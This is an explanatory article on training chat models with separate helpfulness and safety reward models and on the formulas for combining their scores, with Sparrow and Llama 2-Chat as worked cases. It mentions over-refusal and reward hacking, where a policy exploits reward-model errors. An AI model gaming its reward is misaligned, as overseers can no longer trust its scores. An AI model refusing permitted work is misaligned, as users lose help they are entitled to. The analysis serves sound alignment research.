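# Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety: combining their scores or using safety as a constraint

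## Two reward models and the ways to use both scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores that stand in for human judgement. People compare responses, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer and so provides the scores. Developers of chat assistants usually want the assistant to serve the user's request (helpfulness) without causing harm (safety, or harmlessness). Several groups, including DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and a team at Peking University, have scored the two qualities separately. The training algorithm still needs a single signal, so each group had to decide how to combine the two scores, or whether to use one as a limit on the other.

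### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the procedure in three steps. First, labellers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, labellers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. OpenAI used such pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the response's score, instead of predicting the next word. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model so that its responses get higher scores. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

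People often disagree about which response is better. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another in about 73 per cent of cases, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report only about 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers they hired. Reward models therefore predict the probability of a preference. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, with r for the reward model's score:

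P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of three points 95 per cent. Training minimises the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

over all pairs in which people preferred y₁. If the reward model puts the preferred response three points ahead, the loss is about 0.05; if it puts that response three points behind, the loss is about 3.05. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Anyone could add ten to every score without changing a single prediction, and OpenAI used this freedom to shift its scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero. A reward model of this kind can thus rank responses by safety, but its zero does not mark the border between safe and unsafe.

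The policy update usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the response more likely if it scored higher than expected and less likely if it scored lower. PPO also clips each update to keep one batch of responses from changing the probabilities much. OpenAI repeated this process for 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts.

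A policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparison data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and used the other as an independent check. The two models gave similar average scores up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher average scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy was being rewarded for something other than quality.

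The common safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the trained policy π close to the model it started from, π₀:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02, a response that has become a thousand times likelier than it was under the starting model loses about 0.14 points. In *LLAMA 2*, the report on Meta's open chat models, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found the penalty useful for stabilizing training and reducing reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores from the reward model for responses that people rate poorly. They set β to 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected they could have done without the penalty. These values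 aren't directly comparable because the reward scales differ between projects.

### Why one score has trouble with two aims

Refusing is often the best response to a request for help with a crime but close to the worst response to a request for a cover letter. A single reward model for helpfulness and safety must therefore distinguish between kinds of request before it can rank the answers. Touvron and colleagues give this as a reason for training two models, each of which did best on its own kind of data.

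Bai and colleagues provided early measurements of the tension between helpfulness and safety. They collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. A reward model trained on only one set, whichever it was, scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing on the other, so what it learned from one set often led it to prefer the wrong response in the other.

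Bai and colleagues nevertheless trained a single reward model on a mixture of both sets. This worked, and it worked better in larger models. When they raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. They suggest that large models first sort prompts into harmful and reasonable, then score accordingly. On this evidence, one reward model can serve both aims, at least when the prompt makes clear which aim applies.

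*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the labeller's criterion as hidden context, meaning that it affects the label but is not an input to the reward model. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. If 70 per cent of the labels comparing a harmful answer with a refusal follow helpfulness and 30 per cent follow safety, the harmful answer ranks higher. This holds even if the answer is only slightly useful and the harm is severe, because Borda count ignores how much better one response is than another. If the proportions are reversed, the refusal ranks higher. The mix of labels in the dataset therefore determines the trade-off, possibly without anyone having chosen it.

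The same authors trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response, instead of one number, using Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and safety data. The range showed where the two criteria conflicted in the data, which an ordinary reward model hides by averaging. Marking responses down for uncertainty sharply reduced how often the model preferred those that complied with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training).

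A developer can also let annotators make the trade-off by asking them for one overall ranking. This demands a lot of them, as the instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* show. Labellers were to put helpfulness first while producing the training data. In the final evaluations they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. They were advised to use their "best judgment" in hard cases. Vague instructions also have side effects. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who favoured responses with a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

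When annotators label helpfulness and harmlessness separately, they don't have to trade one off against the other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from a Peking University team, illustrates this with a question about how to become a serial killer. One response answers in full, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator can correctly label the first more helpful and the second more harmless, whereas a single ranking would have lost one of those judgments.

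Safety training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a request it should have answered. OpenAI's InstructGPT team named this risk in 2022. Bai and colleagues saw a related problem at an earlier stage of their project, when many policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to harmlessness being the easier score to raise, since a model needs only to recognise a harmful request and say that it cannot answer, while helpfulness takes skill. Their data collection made the problem worse. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at every turn, so the comparisons contained many examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it.

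A separate safety model can still favour bare refusals, just as a mixed model can. But having two models lets developers adjust the trade-off between helpfulness and safety by changing the rule that combines the scores, which anyone on the project can read and alter. With a single model, the labels and data mixture determine the trade-off, so changing it requires relabelling the data or retraining the reward model.

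### Sum, product, switch and constraint

Here, h is the helpfulness score of a response and s is its safety score, where higher is safer. Some designs replace s with a cost c, where higher is more harmful. The methods in use reduce to four formulas, and developers can add a KL penalty to any of them.

A sum adds the scores with a fixed weight w:

r = h + w·s, or equivalently r = h − w·c

The second form is the weighted sum that the Safe RLHF paper calls reward shaping. If c = b − s for some border b, the two forms differ only by the constant w·b, so they rank responses the same way. Mu and colleagues add a safety term to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. A weighted sum trades safety against helpfulness at a fixed rate. With w = 2, a tenth of a point of safety is worth two tenths of a point of helpfulness, whether the response is nearly harmless or plainly dangerous.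 Enough helpfulness can therefore make up for any lack of safety, unless the range of the scores prevents it.

A product multiplies them:

r = h·s, with both scores between 0 and 1

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this reward as the one OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5. A response with a safety score of zero gets zero reward, however helpful it is. The safer a response is, the more extra helpfulness adds to its reward. Raising the helpfulness score by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the reward when the safety score is 0.9, and 0.01 when it is 0.1.

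Comparing a "sum" of scores with a "product" means little unless the scale of the scores is known. Adding the logarithms of the helpfulness and safety scores ranks individual responses exactly as multiplying the scores does, since log(h·s) = log h + log s. Training to maximize an average can still give different results, because the average of a logarithm is not the logarithm of the average. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) makes the related point that a sum of suitably transformed rewards behaves like a logical "and", high only when both rewards are high. In its experiments, the transformed sum beat the plain one, both in reinforcement learning and when the researchers drew many responses and kept the one with the highest reward.

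A switch uses one score at a time:

r = s if the prompt carries a safety tag or s is below a threshold t; otherwise r = h

Meta's Llama 2-Chat used this rule with t = 0.15. The rule uses only one score at a time, so improving a response on the other score doesn't increase its reward. The tags and the threshold therefore determine the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

A constraint leaves the helpfulness score alone and restricts the policy:

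maximise the average of h, subject to: average of c ≤ limit

Dai and colleagues first wrote the condition for every single response, c ≤ 0, and then relaxed it to an average, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of all possible responses. To solve the problem they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on cost that changes during training:

maximise: average of h − λ · (average of c − limit)

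While the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and gives cost more weight; once the policy meets the limit, λ falls. At any moment the objective is a weighted sum with weight λ, but the developer chooses the limit and training adjusts λ. The limit applies to the policy's average cost, whereas a sum, a product or a switch is applied to each response separately.

In this literature, "reward model" refers to several kinds of scoring function. Meta trained two ordinary reward models, both on comparisons. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model partly on comparisons and partly as a classifier of safe and unsafe responses, so its zero marks the boundary between the two, whereas the zero of a plain Bradley-Terry score has no such meaning. Mu and colleagues use a small linear function as their safety term. Another language model estimates the probability that statements such as "the response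 contains a short apology" are true, and the function adds up those probabilities with fitted weights. In OpenAI's later work, s measures how well a response complies with a written content policy. The choice of signal limits which formula can be used. Multiplying the scores requires that they have a floor at zero, and a constraint requires a cost with a meaningful limit. A sum works with almost any scale, but its weight must be set to match.

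### One prompt, four responses

To compare the methods on one example, suppose that a user asks how thieves get into cars with keyless entry, and that the policy can give only four responses. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are accurate.

| Response | Content | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full harmful answer | Equipment, settings and steps for opening a car | 0.90 | 0.05 |
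| B: bare refusal | One sentence declining to help | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| C: safe partial answer | The general principle, and how owners can protect a car | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| D: borderline answer | The equipment and an outline of the steps, without settings | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Recent work favours responses like C. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training research that moves from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. D is harder to classify, since some readers would find its outline harmless and others would not. The responses rank A, D, C, B by helpfulness and B, C, D, A by safety. No response beats another on both scores, so the choice depends entirely on the rule for combining them.

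## Sparrow (2022): adding a rule score to a preference score

Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind presented in September 2022, used two of these formulas. DeepMind trained it with a sum of normalised scores and used a product to choose its final answer from a few candidates. On the keyless-entry prompt, both formulas rank the safe partial answer first, but only one ranks the full harmful answer below the bare refusal.

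*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) introduced Sparrow, which was built to answer factual questions with evidence from web searches while following a written list of rules. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), describes it as a "research model and proof of concept". The announcement includes an exchange close to the running example, in which a user asks how to hotwire a car. Sparrow declines because the advice could lead to breaking the law, then asks whether the user wants to know about anything else.

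### A preference model and a rule model

Both reward models started as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. For the preference model, participants read several replies to the same message and chose the one they liked most. The model learned a score from these choices using the Bradley-Terry method. Some replies cited web evidence and others did not, so the model could learn when an answer needed support. Participants could take anything into account, including harm, so the preference score only roughly measures helpfulness.

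DeepMind wrote 23 rules in plain English for the rule model. One is "don't make threatening statements"; others restrict harmful advice or forbid Sparrow from claiming to be a person. A participant received one rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether the attempt worked. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke the rule. Because the rule's text is part of the input, one model can serve all 23.

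Asking whether a reply gave medical advice is narrower than asking which of two replies is more harmful. Glaese and colleagues found that asking about each rule separately produced more targeted judgements and more efficient reward models. The rule model outputs a probability, so unlike a Bradley-Terry score it has a fixed scale, and a 0 or 1 means the same for every rule. But this probability doesn't measure severity. A reply that certainly threatens the user and one that certainly claims to be human both get a 1 on the rule they break. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards later used a language model to grade replies against rules, and other researchers tried classifiers like Sparrow's as the cost in constrained training.

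### The training reward

Write p for the preference score of a response and q₁ to q₂₃ for the probabilities that it keeps each of the rules. The training reward in the paper's appendix has this form:

reward = N(p) + (N(q₁) + … + N(q₂₃)) / 23 + validity term + brevity term

N stands for normalisation. It subtracts a running mean of the score and divides by a running standard deviation, both estimated as training goes on:

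N(z) = (z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z)

The last two terms come from ordinary code rather than a learned model. The validity term penalises output in the wrong format, and the brevity term penalises length. Sparrow also wrote the user's turns in some training conversations, but the rule scores applied only to its turns as the assistant. The learning algorithm was advantage actor-critic, a simpler relative of PPO.

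Sparrow uses normalisation because the preference score has no natural unit, while the rule scores lie between 0 and 1. *Two is better than one* (2026) tested what happens without it, in a setting unrelated to safety. One reward lay between 0 and 1, and the other measured the model's certainty on a scale that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the researchers combined the two before normalising, accuracy fell, and the certainty reward influenced the updates roughly ten times as much as the other reward.

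Dividing by the standard deviations also sets a weight, even if nobody chooses one. For a helpfulness score h and a single safety score s, with standard deviations σₕ and σₛ, the normalised sum ranks responses exactly as this weighted sum does:

h + w·s, with w = σₕ / σₛ

Across the four responses to the keyless-entry prompt, σₕ is 0.31 and σₛ is 0.35, so w is about 0.88. The harmful answer scores 0.80 higher than the refusal in helpfulness and 0.90 lower in safety. The refusal would need w to be above 0.89 to get the higher combined score, so the harmful answer ranks narrowly above it.

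| Response | h | s | Plain sum h + s | Normalised sum | Product h·s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.45 | 0.045 |
| B: bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.49 | 0.095 |
| C: safe partial answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| D: borderline answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Training on the normalised sum would make A and B less likely and C and D more likely. The near tie between A and B matters most for a policy that hasn't yet learned to write anything like C. If it produces only full answers and bare refusals, a reward with this weight does little to train it towards refusals.

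Sparrow's running statistics come from many prompts, so the real weight on safety depended on how widely the scores varied across all of training, and that variation changes with the policy. Once violations become rare, the safety scores barely differ, so σₛ shrinks and each remaining violation lowers the reward more. In the example, B overtakes C when w rises above 3.3, which would happen if σₛ fell below about 0.09 while σₕ stayed the same. Even with no change in settings, a policy that had mostly stopped breaking rules could then get a higher reward for refusing outright than for a safe and useful answer.

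### Averaging over 23 rules

If a response clearly breaks one rule, scoring 0.01, and keeps the other 22, scoring 1 on each, the arithmetic mean of its rule scores is 0.957, which looks nearly perfect. How much the violation lowers the reward in training depends on whether the scores are normalised before or after averaging. In the main text, Glaese and colleagues average the rule scores and then normalise the result, but in the appendix formula above, they normalise each score before averaging.

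A simple case shows the size of the difference. Suppose each of the 23 rules is broken by 2 per cent of responses, independently of the other rules, and the scores are exactly 0 or 1. Each rule score then has a standard deviation of 0.14. In the appendix version, which normalises first, breaking a rule lowers its normalised score by 1/0.14, or about 7.1, and averaging over the 23 rules reduces this penalty to 0.31. In the main-text version, which averages first, breaking a rule lowers the mean by 0.043. The mean has a standard deviation of only 0.029, so the penalty after normalisation is about 1.5. Both penalties are in standard deviations of the preference score, so a response needs a preference score 0.31 standard deviations higher to make up for a broken rule in the appendix version, and about 1.5 higher in the main-text version.

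The two versions differ by a factor of √23, or about 4.8, when violations are independent, and they are the same when responses that break one rule break all of them. Real violations probably fall between these two cases, since an insult may well also break the rule against hateful comments. The order of two routine steps can therefore change the weight on safety severalfold.

*LaMDA* (2022), on an earlier dialogue system from Google, avoided this dilution when labelling its data. Three crowdworkers checked each response against every safety objective. The response was labelled 1 if at least two of them found no violation on each objective, and 0 if it failed any objective.

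### Normalising within a group of responses

Normalising rewards before adding them has since been applied to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO draws several responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the rest of the group, so it doesn't need the extra model that PPO trains to estimate the expected reward. With several rewards, researchers have usually added them first and normalised the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, that this loses information. Suppose two responses each receive two rewards of 0 or 1. If their totals are 0 and 1, the normalised values are −0.71 and 0.71. If their totals are 0 and 2, the normalised values are the same, although the better response now satisfies both criteria. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, and then rescales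 the results over the whole batch.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which adopts GDPO, describes another weakness of adding rewards before normalizing them. When one reward tends to rise as the other falls, their sum varies little, and dividing by that small spread magnifies noise. Helpfulness and safety scores often move this way on harmful requests. In the keyless-entry example, their standard deviations are 0.31 and 0.35, but the standard deviation of their sum is only 0.17.

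However, normalising the rewards separately doesn't resolve a direct conflict between them. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so ordinary GRPO learns nothing from the group. They write that GDPO would give non-zero values here. Each reward's normalised values are non-zero, but the second set is the negative of the first, so with equal weights they cancel and every response still ends at zero. If the first reward were helpfulness and the second safety, this group would contain two harmful answers and a refusal. With unequal weights, the reward with the larger weight alone determines which responses training favours.

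Harmless prompts cause a different problem. The responses to a question about cooking might all have safety scores between 0.98 and 0.99. Dividing by the spread within that group makes a meaningless difference in safety count as much as a real difference in helpfulness. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* relies on a small constant in the divisor to stabilize a reward that hardly varies, but this only helps if the constant is large compared with the spread. Sparrow's running statistics work better here because they draw on many prompts, including some where the safety scores differ widely.

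In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, GDPO beat GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by up to 6.3 per cent and kept more of the answers short. The rewards measured qualities such as correctness, format, length and bugs. None measured safety, but one finding may still apply to it. When one objective was much easier than another, the model often maximised the easy one, and even large differences in weight did not always correct this. Bai and colleagues had found that harmlessness was the easier score to raise, so a weight that looks balanced could still produce a model that mostly refuses. Liu and colleagues had more success when they counted the easy reward only once the harder one had reached a threshold.

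### Choosing among eight candidates

When it answered a user, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four without evidence and four that each drew on a different search result. It then showed the one with the highest value of this formula:

score = [e^p / (e^p + e^m)] · (q₁ · q₂ · … · q₂₃)^(1/23)

Here m is the average preference score on a validation set. The first factor equals σ(p − m), which turns the unbounded preference score into a number between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this number is the probability that people would prefer this reply to one with an average score. The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

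With a single safety score, this is the product in the last column of the table, where the refusal scores higher than the harmful answer (0.095 versus 0.045). The user sees only the highest-scoring candidate, so this order matters only when no other candidate scores higher than both A and B.

A single bad rule score lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, but not by much. With one rule at 0.01 and the other 22 at 1, the geometric mean is 0.82. A reply of average quality that follows every rule scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A reply that clearly breaks one rule matches that score once its first factor reaches 0.61, meaning that 61 per cent of people would choose it over an average reply.

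Suppose that, in the running example, the safety scores in the table are scores on the rule against helping with crime, and that all four responses keep the other 22 rules perfectly. Taking the 23rd root raises A's safety factor from 0.05 to 0.88. The final scores are then 0.79 for A, 0.77 for D, 0.59 for C and 0.10 for B. A, the full harmful answer, comes first, and the order is the same as ranking by helpfulness alone.

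Leaving out the root would restore the earlier product, but it would also penalize good replies for slight uncertainty on every rule. A good reply that scored 0.95 on each of the 23 rules would have a safety factor of 0.31 instead of 0.95. The root prevents this, but it also reduces the penalty for a single clear violation.

LaMDA made the same choice by dropping every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranking the rest by quality alone, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interest. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves B and C, and C wins on helpfulness. A threshold of 0.3 also admits D, which then wins, and a threshold of 0.85 leaves only the bare refusal.

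Some later evidence supports multiplying squashed scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives a transformation to apply to each reward before adding them, and the logarithm of Sparrow's first factor, log σ(p − m), is the same transformation. The paper compares a response that beats a reference answer 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that beats it 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. The raw Bradley-Terry scores have the same sum for both responses, but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

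Sparrow's procedure closely resembles the test in which the transformed sum beat the plain sum at picking from many responses. The researchers drew up to 191 responses per prompt and counted a win when the chosen one beat the starting model's median on both qualities. For the plain sum, they tried nine weights and reported the best. Picking among responses involves no training, so the advantage came from how the scores were combined. The reward models were small, with 220 million parameters, and a larger model trained on the same preference data judged the responses.

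Sparrow uses the same reference point m for all prompts, whereas *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* estimates a separate one for each prompt. This difference may matter because Bradley-Terry training never compares responses to different prompts, so scores on one prompt can all be several points higher than on another even if the responses are no better. If two candidates score 0 and 1 points above m, their first factors are 0.50 and 0.73. If they score 4 and 5 points above it, the factors are 0.98 and 0.99, and the preference score has almost no effect on the choice. In that paper's reinforcement learning test on helpfulness, a fixed reference point gave worse results than leaving the reward untransformed.

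### Results under adversarial probing

Glaese and colleagues measured safety by giving participants one rule each and asking them to make the agent break it. They tested the first 18 of the 23 rules, and the participants judged whether the agent had broken their rule. The full system, which used reinforcement learning and chose among eight candidate responses, broke the rule in 8 per cent of conversations. According to Google DeepMind, the original dialogue model, which had only a prompt to guide it, broke the rules about three times as often.

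Each preference comparison began with a question from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Participants chose the best of four models' replies, two that cited evidence and two that did not. They preferred the full system most often, and it also broke the rules least often. Every model was preferred more often when it chose its reply from eight candidates. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the drop in violations compared with the prompted and supervised models. In a separate test on factual questions, participants judged Sparrow's answers both plausible and supported by evidence 78 per cent of the time.

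The best evidence on what the second reward model contributed is an ablation, in which the team trained versions of the agent without parts of the method. Every version trained with reinforcement learning had a higher preference score than the supervised model it started from. Training on the preference reward alone increased rule violations on ordinary information-seeking questions, apparently because the agent learned to be more forthcoming in general. Violations were lowest when training included both the rule reward and adversarial conversations, and preference still improved. The rule score therefore helps reduce violations, but it needs training prompts that are likely to lead to them.

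The ablation is limited because it used models from an earlier stage of the project and relied on the reward models for scoring. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes would have looked better than it was. The ablation also varied only which rewards the agent received, not how they were combined, so it doesn't indicate whether a product, another weight or a constraint would have done better than the normalised sum.

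Sparrow was no better than the prompted model at avoiding stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical advice or even a malicious opinion, since the web has plenty of both. Second, they had collected less data on some of these rules, and none on legal advice, where the rule model had only the wording of the rule to go on. The first reason fits the additive reward well, because participants tended to prefer replies with evidence, and when the scores are added, that extra preference can offset the penalty for a broken rule.

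The rule score applies to one conversation at a time, so it doesn't measure patterns that appear only across many conversations, and no formula for combining scores would fix this. Glaese and colleagues found that Sparrow could follow the rules and still show distributional biases, such as linking certain jobs with one gender across many answers when no single answer breaks a rule.

The Sparrow researchers also considered the balance between preference and rule-following unresolved, and wanted whoever deploys the model to be able to set it at test time. The training reward doesn't allow this, because its weight is built into the policy during training. The formula for choosing among candidates could allow it if a developer raised its rule factor to an adjustable power. In the example where the 23rd root ranked the full harmful answer first, an exponent of 10 is enough to rank the safe partial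 answer first again, provided the policy has written one among its eight candidates.

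## Llama 2-Chat (2023): switching between a safety score and a helpfulness score

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness for Llama 2-Chat, a family of open chat models it released in 2023. During reinforcement learning, it rewarded each response with one of the two scores, not a weighted combination. On the keyless-entry prompt, this rule ranks the safe partial answer second, behind the bare refusal if Meta has tagged the prompt as risky and behind the borderline answer if it hasn't.

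### Training the two reward models

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and chose the better of two responses, each from a different version of the model. They rated how much better it was on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". For the helpfulness data, they judged how well the responses met the request. For the safety data, they wrote prompts that they expected to provoke unsafe behaviour, chose the safer response and marked which responses were safe. In 18 per cent of the safety comparisons, only the preferred response was safe. Both were safe in 47 per cent, and neither was in 35 per cent. Altogether, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

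Meta started both reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they had the same knowledge as the model they judged. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, combined with equal parts of its safety comparisons and public datasets. It trained the safety model on 90 per cent safety comparisons, some of them from Anthropic, and 10 per cent helpfulness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues found that including the helpfulness comparisons especially improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. Such responses may differ mainly in quality, and safety comparisons provide little information about that. Because of this mixture, the safety score also partly reflects helpfulness.

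Meta added a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss, which grew with the strength of the annotator's preference:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)

In the larger of two versions, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for progressively weaker preferences. With m = 3, a three-point lead for the preferred response gives a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.05 without a margin, and the lead must reach six points to bring the loss down to 0.05. On the helpfulness test set, the larger margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1 to 80.7 per cent, but average accuracy only from 62.5 to 62.9 per cent. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues said could be a problem for PPO.

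A score threshold has no fixed meaning under Bradley-Terry training alone, so Meta had reason to train the safety model with a second loss for distinguishing safe responses from unsafe ones. With this loss, 90.4 per cent of unsafe responses scored below 0.5, compared with 73.0 per cent without it.

Meta then tested each model on both kinds of comparison. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the annotators' choice higher. The "clear" columns cover only pairs in which annotators rated one response "significantly better".

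| Reward model | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 89.9 |
| Safety model | 56.2 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 94.3 |

The helpfulness reward model is 7 percentage points more accurate than the safety model on helpfulness comparisons. The safety model leads by only 1.7 points on safety comparisons, but its lead is larger on pairs where one response is clearly better. It is wrong on 5.7 per cent of those pairs, compared with 10.1 per cent for the helpfulness model.

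The helpfulness model probably did well on safety partly because its training data included safety comparisons. Unlike the single-purpose reward models of Bai and colleagues, neither of Meta's did worse than guessing on the other kind of comparison. The test doesn't show that two models are better than one, because it didn't compare them with a single model trained for both aims.

The two scores can still differ sharply on the same response. In an appendix, Touvron and colleagues plot both scores for responses from the safety test set and find safe responses with low helpfulness scores and unsafe ones with high helpfulness scores. In one example, a user asks how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and a response explaining the steps scores 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. In another, a user wants to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run, and the model's refusal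 scores 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

### From two scores to one reward

Meta had tagged the prompts in its dataset that might lead to unsafe responses. The rule for PPO first selects a score u:

u = s if the prompt has a safety tag or s < 0.15; otherwise u = h

It then converts this score into the reward:

total reward = whiten(logit(u)) − β · (KL term), where logit(u) = log(u / (1 − u))

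The logit reverses the sigmoid that maps the reward model's output to between 0 and 1. Touvron and colleagues then normalise the result by whitening it, which they found important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

Neither step changes which of two responses gets the higher reward, but the logit stretches differences near 0 and 1. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to its logit, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.54 adds only 0.16. Meta normalised the score after selecting it, whereas Sparrow's training normalised the scores before adding them. A safety score of 0.8 on one prompt and a helpfulness score of 0.8 on another therefore count as equally good, although the two scales may not be equivalent.

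For the keyless-entry prompt, the selected scores are:

| Response | h | s | u if tagged | u if untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B: bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| C: safe partial answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D: borderline answer | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

With the tag, B wins because helpfulness has no effect. Without it, A's safety score is below the threshold, but D's score of 0.40 is high enough for D to win on helpfulness. Adding or multiplying the scores puts C first, because C does fairly well on both. The switch uses only one score for each response, so it gives C no credit for that balance, and removing the tag can change the best response from a one-sentence refusal to an outline of how thieves work.

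Llama 2-Chat's actual behaviour was less extreme. Meta's safety tests included a question about the mechanics of starting a car without a key. The 70-billion-parameter model declined to explain hotwiring, then suggested reading about keyless entry systems and remote starters or calling a locksmith. This response falls between B and C. Under Meta's guidelines, responses should explain the risks and add further information where possible, so its annotators may have preferred refusals with an explanation to those without one. If the safety model learned this preference, it could score C higher than B, and the switch would then favour C on a tagged prompt.

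### What the threshold misses

On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the responses scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but only 55 per cent of all unsafe responses scored that low (a recall of 0.55).

The other 45 per cent of unsafe responses matter less on tagged prompts, where the safety score applies anyway. On untagged prompts, the rule scores them on helpfulness alone. If recall is the same there, this affects about 450 of every 1,000 unsafe responses. For example, the explanation of the Ponzi scheme would receive its safety score of 0.21 on a tagged prompt, but its helpfulness score of 0.98 on an untagged one.

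Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch more unsafe responses, about 90 per cent of them judging by the test of the second loss. It would also catch D in the example, so C would win on the untagged prompt. However, more safe responses would fall below the threshold too.

Even at 0.15, such false alarms could be common on ordinary prompts. If the test set had the same share of unsafe responses as the safety data overall, about 44 per cent, a precision of 0.89 implies that about 5 per cent of safe responses also scored below 0.15. If only 1 per cent of responses to ordinary prompts are unsafe and the same error rates hold, about nine in ten of the responses below the threshold are safe. The safety model probably makes fewer mistakes on requests for recipes and cover letters than on adversarial prompts. But each mistake replaces a good answer's helpfulness score with a very low safety score,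 which discourages the answer.

The reward also jumps at the threshold. For example, if two nearly useless responses to an untagged prompt both have h = 0.05, the one with s = 0.14 gets its safety score, 0.14, while the one with s = 0.16 gets its helpfulness score, 0.05. The slightly safer response therefore gets the lower reward. This reversal can happen only when h is below 0.15, as with a hostile reply that ignores the question, and it probably has little effect on training.

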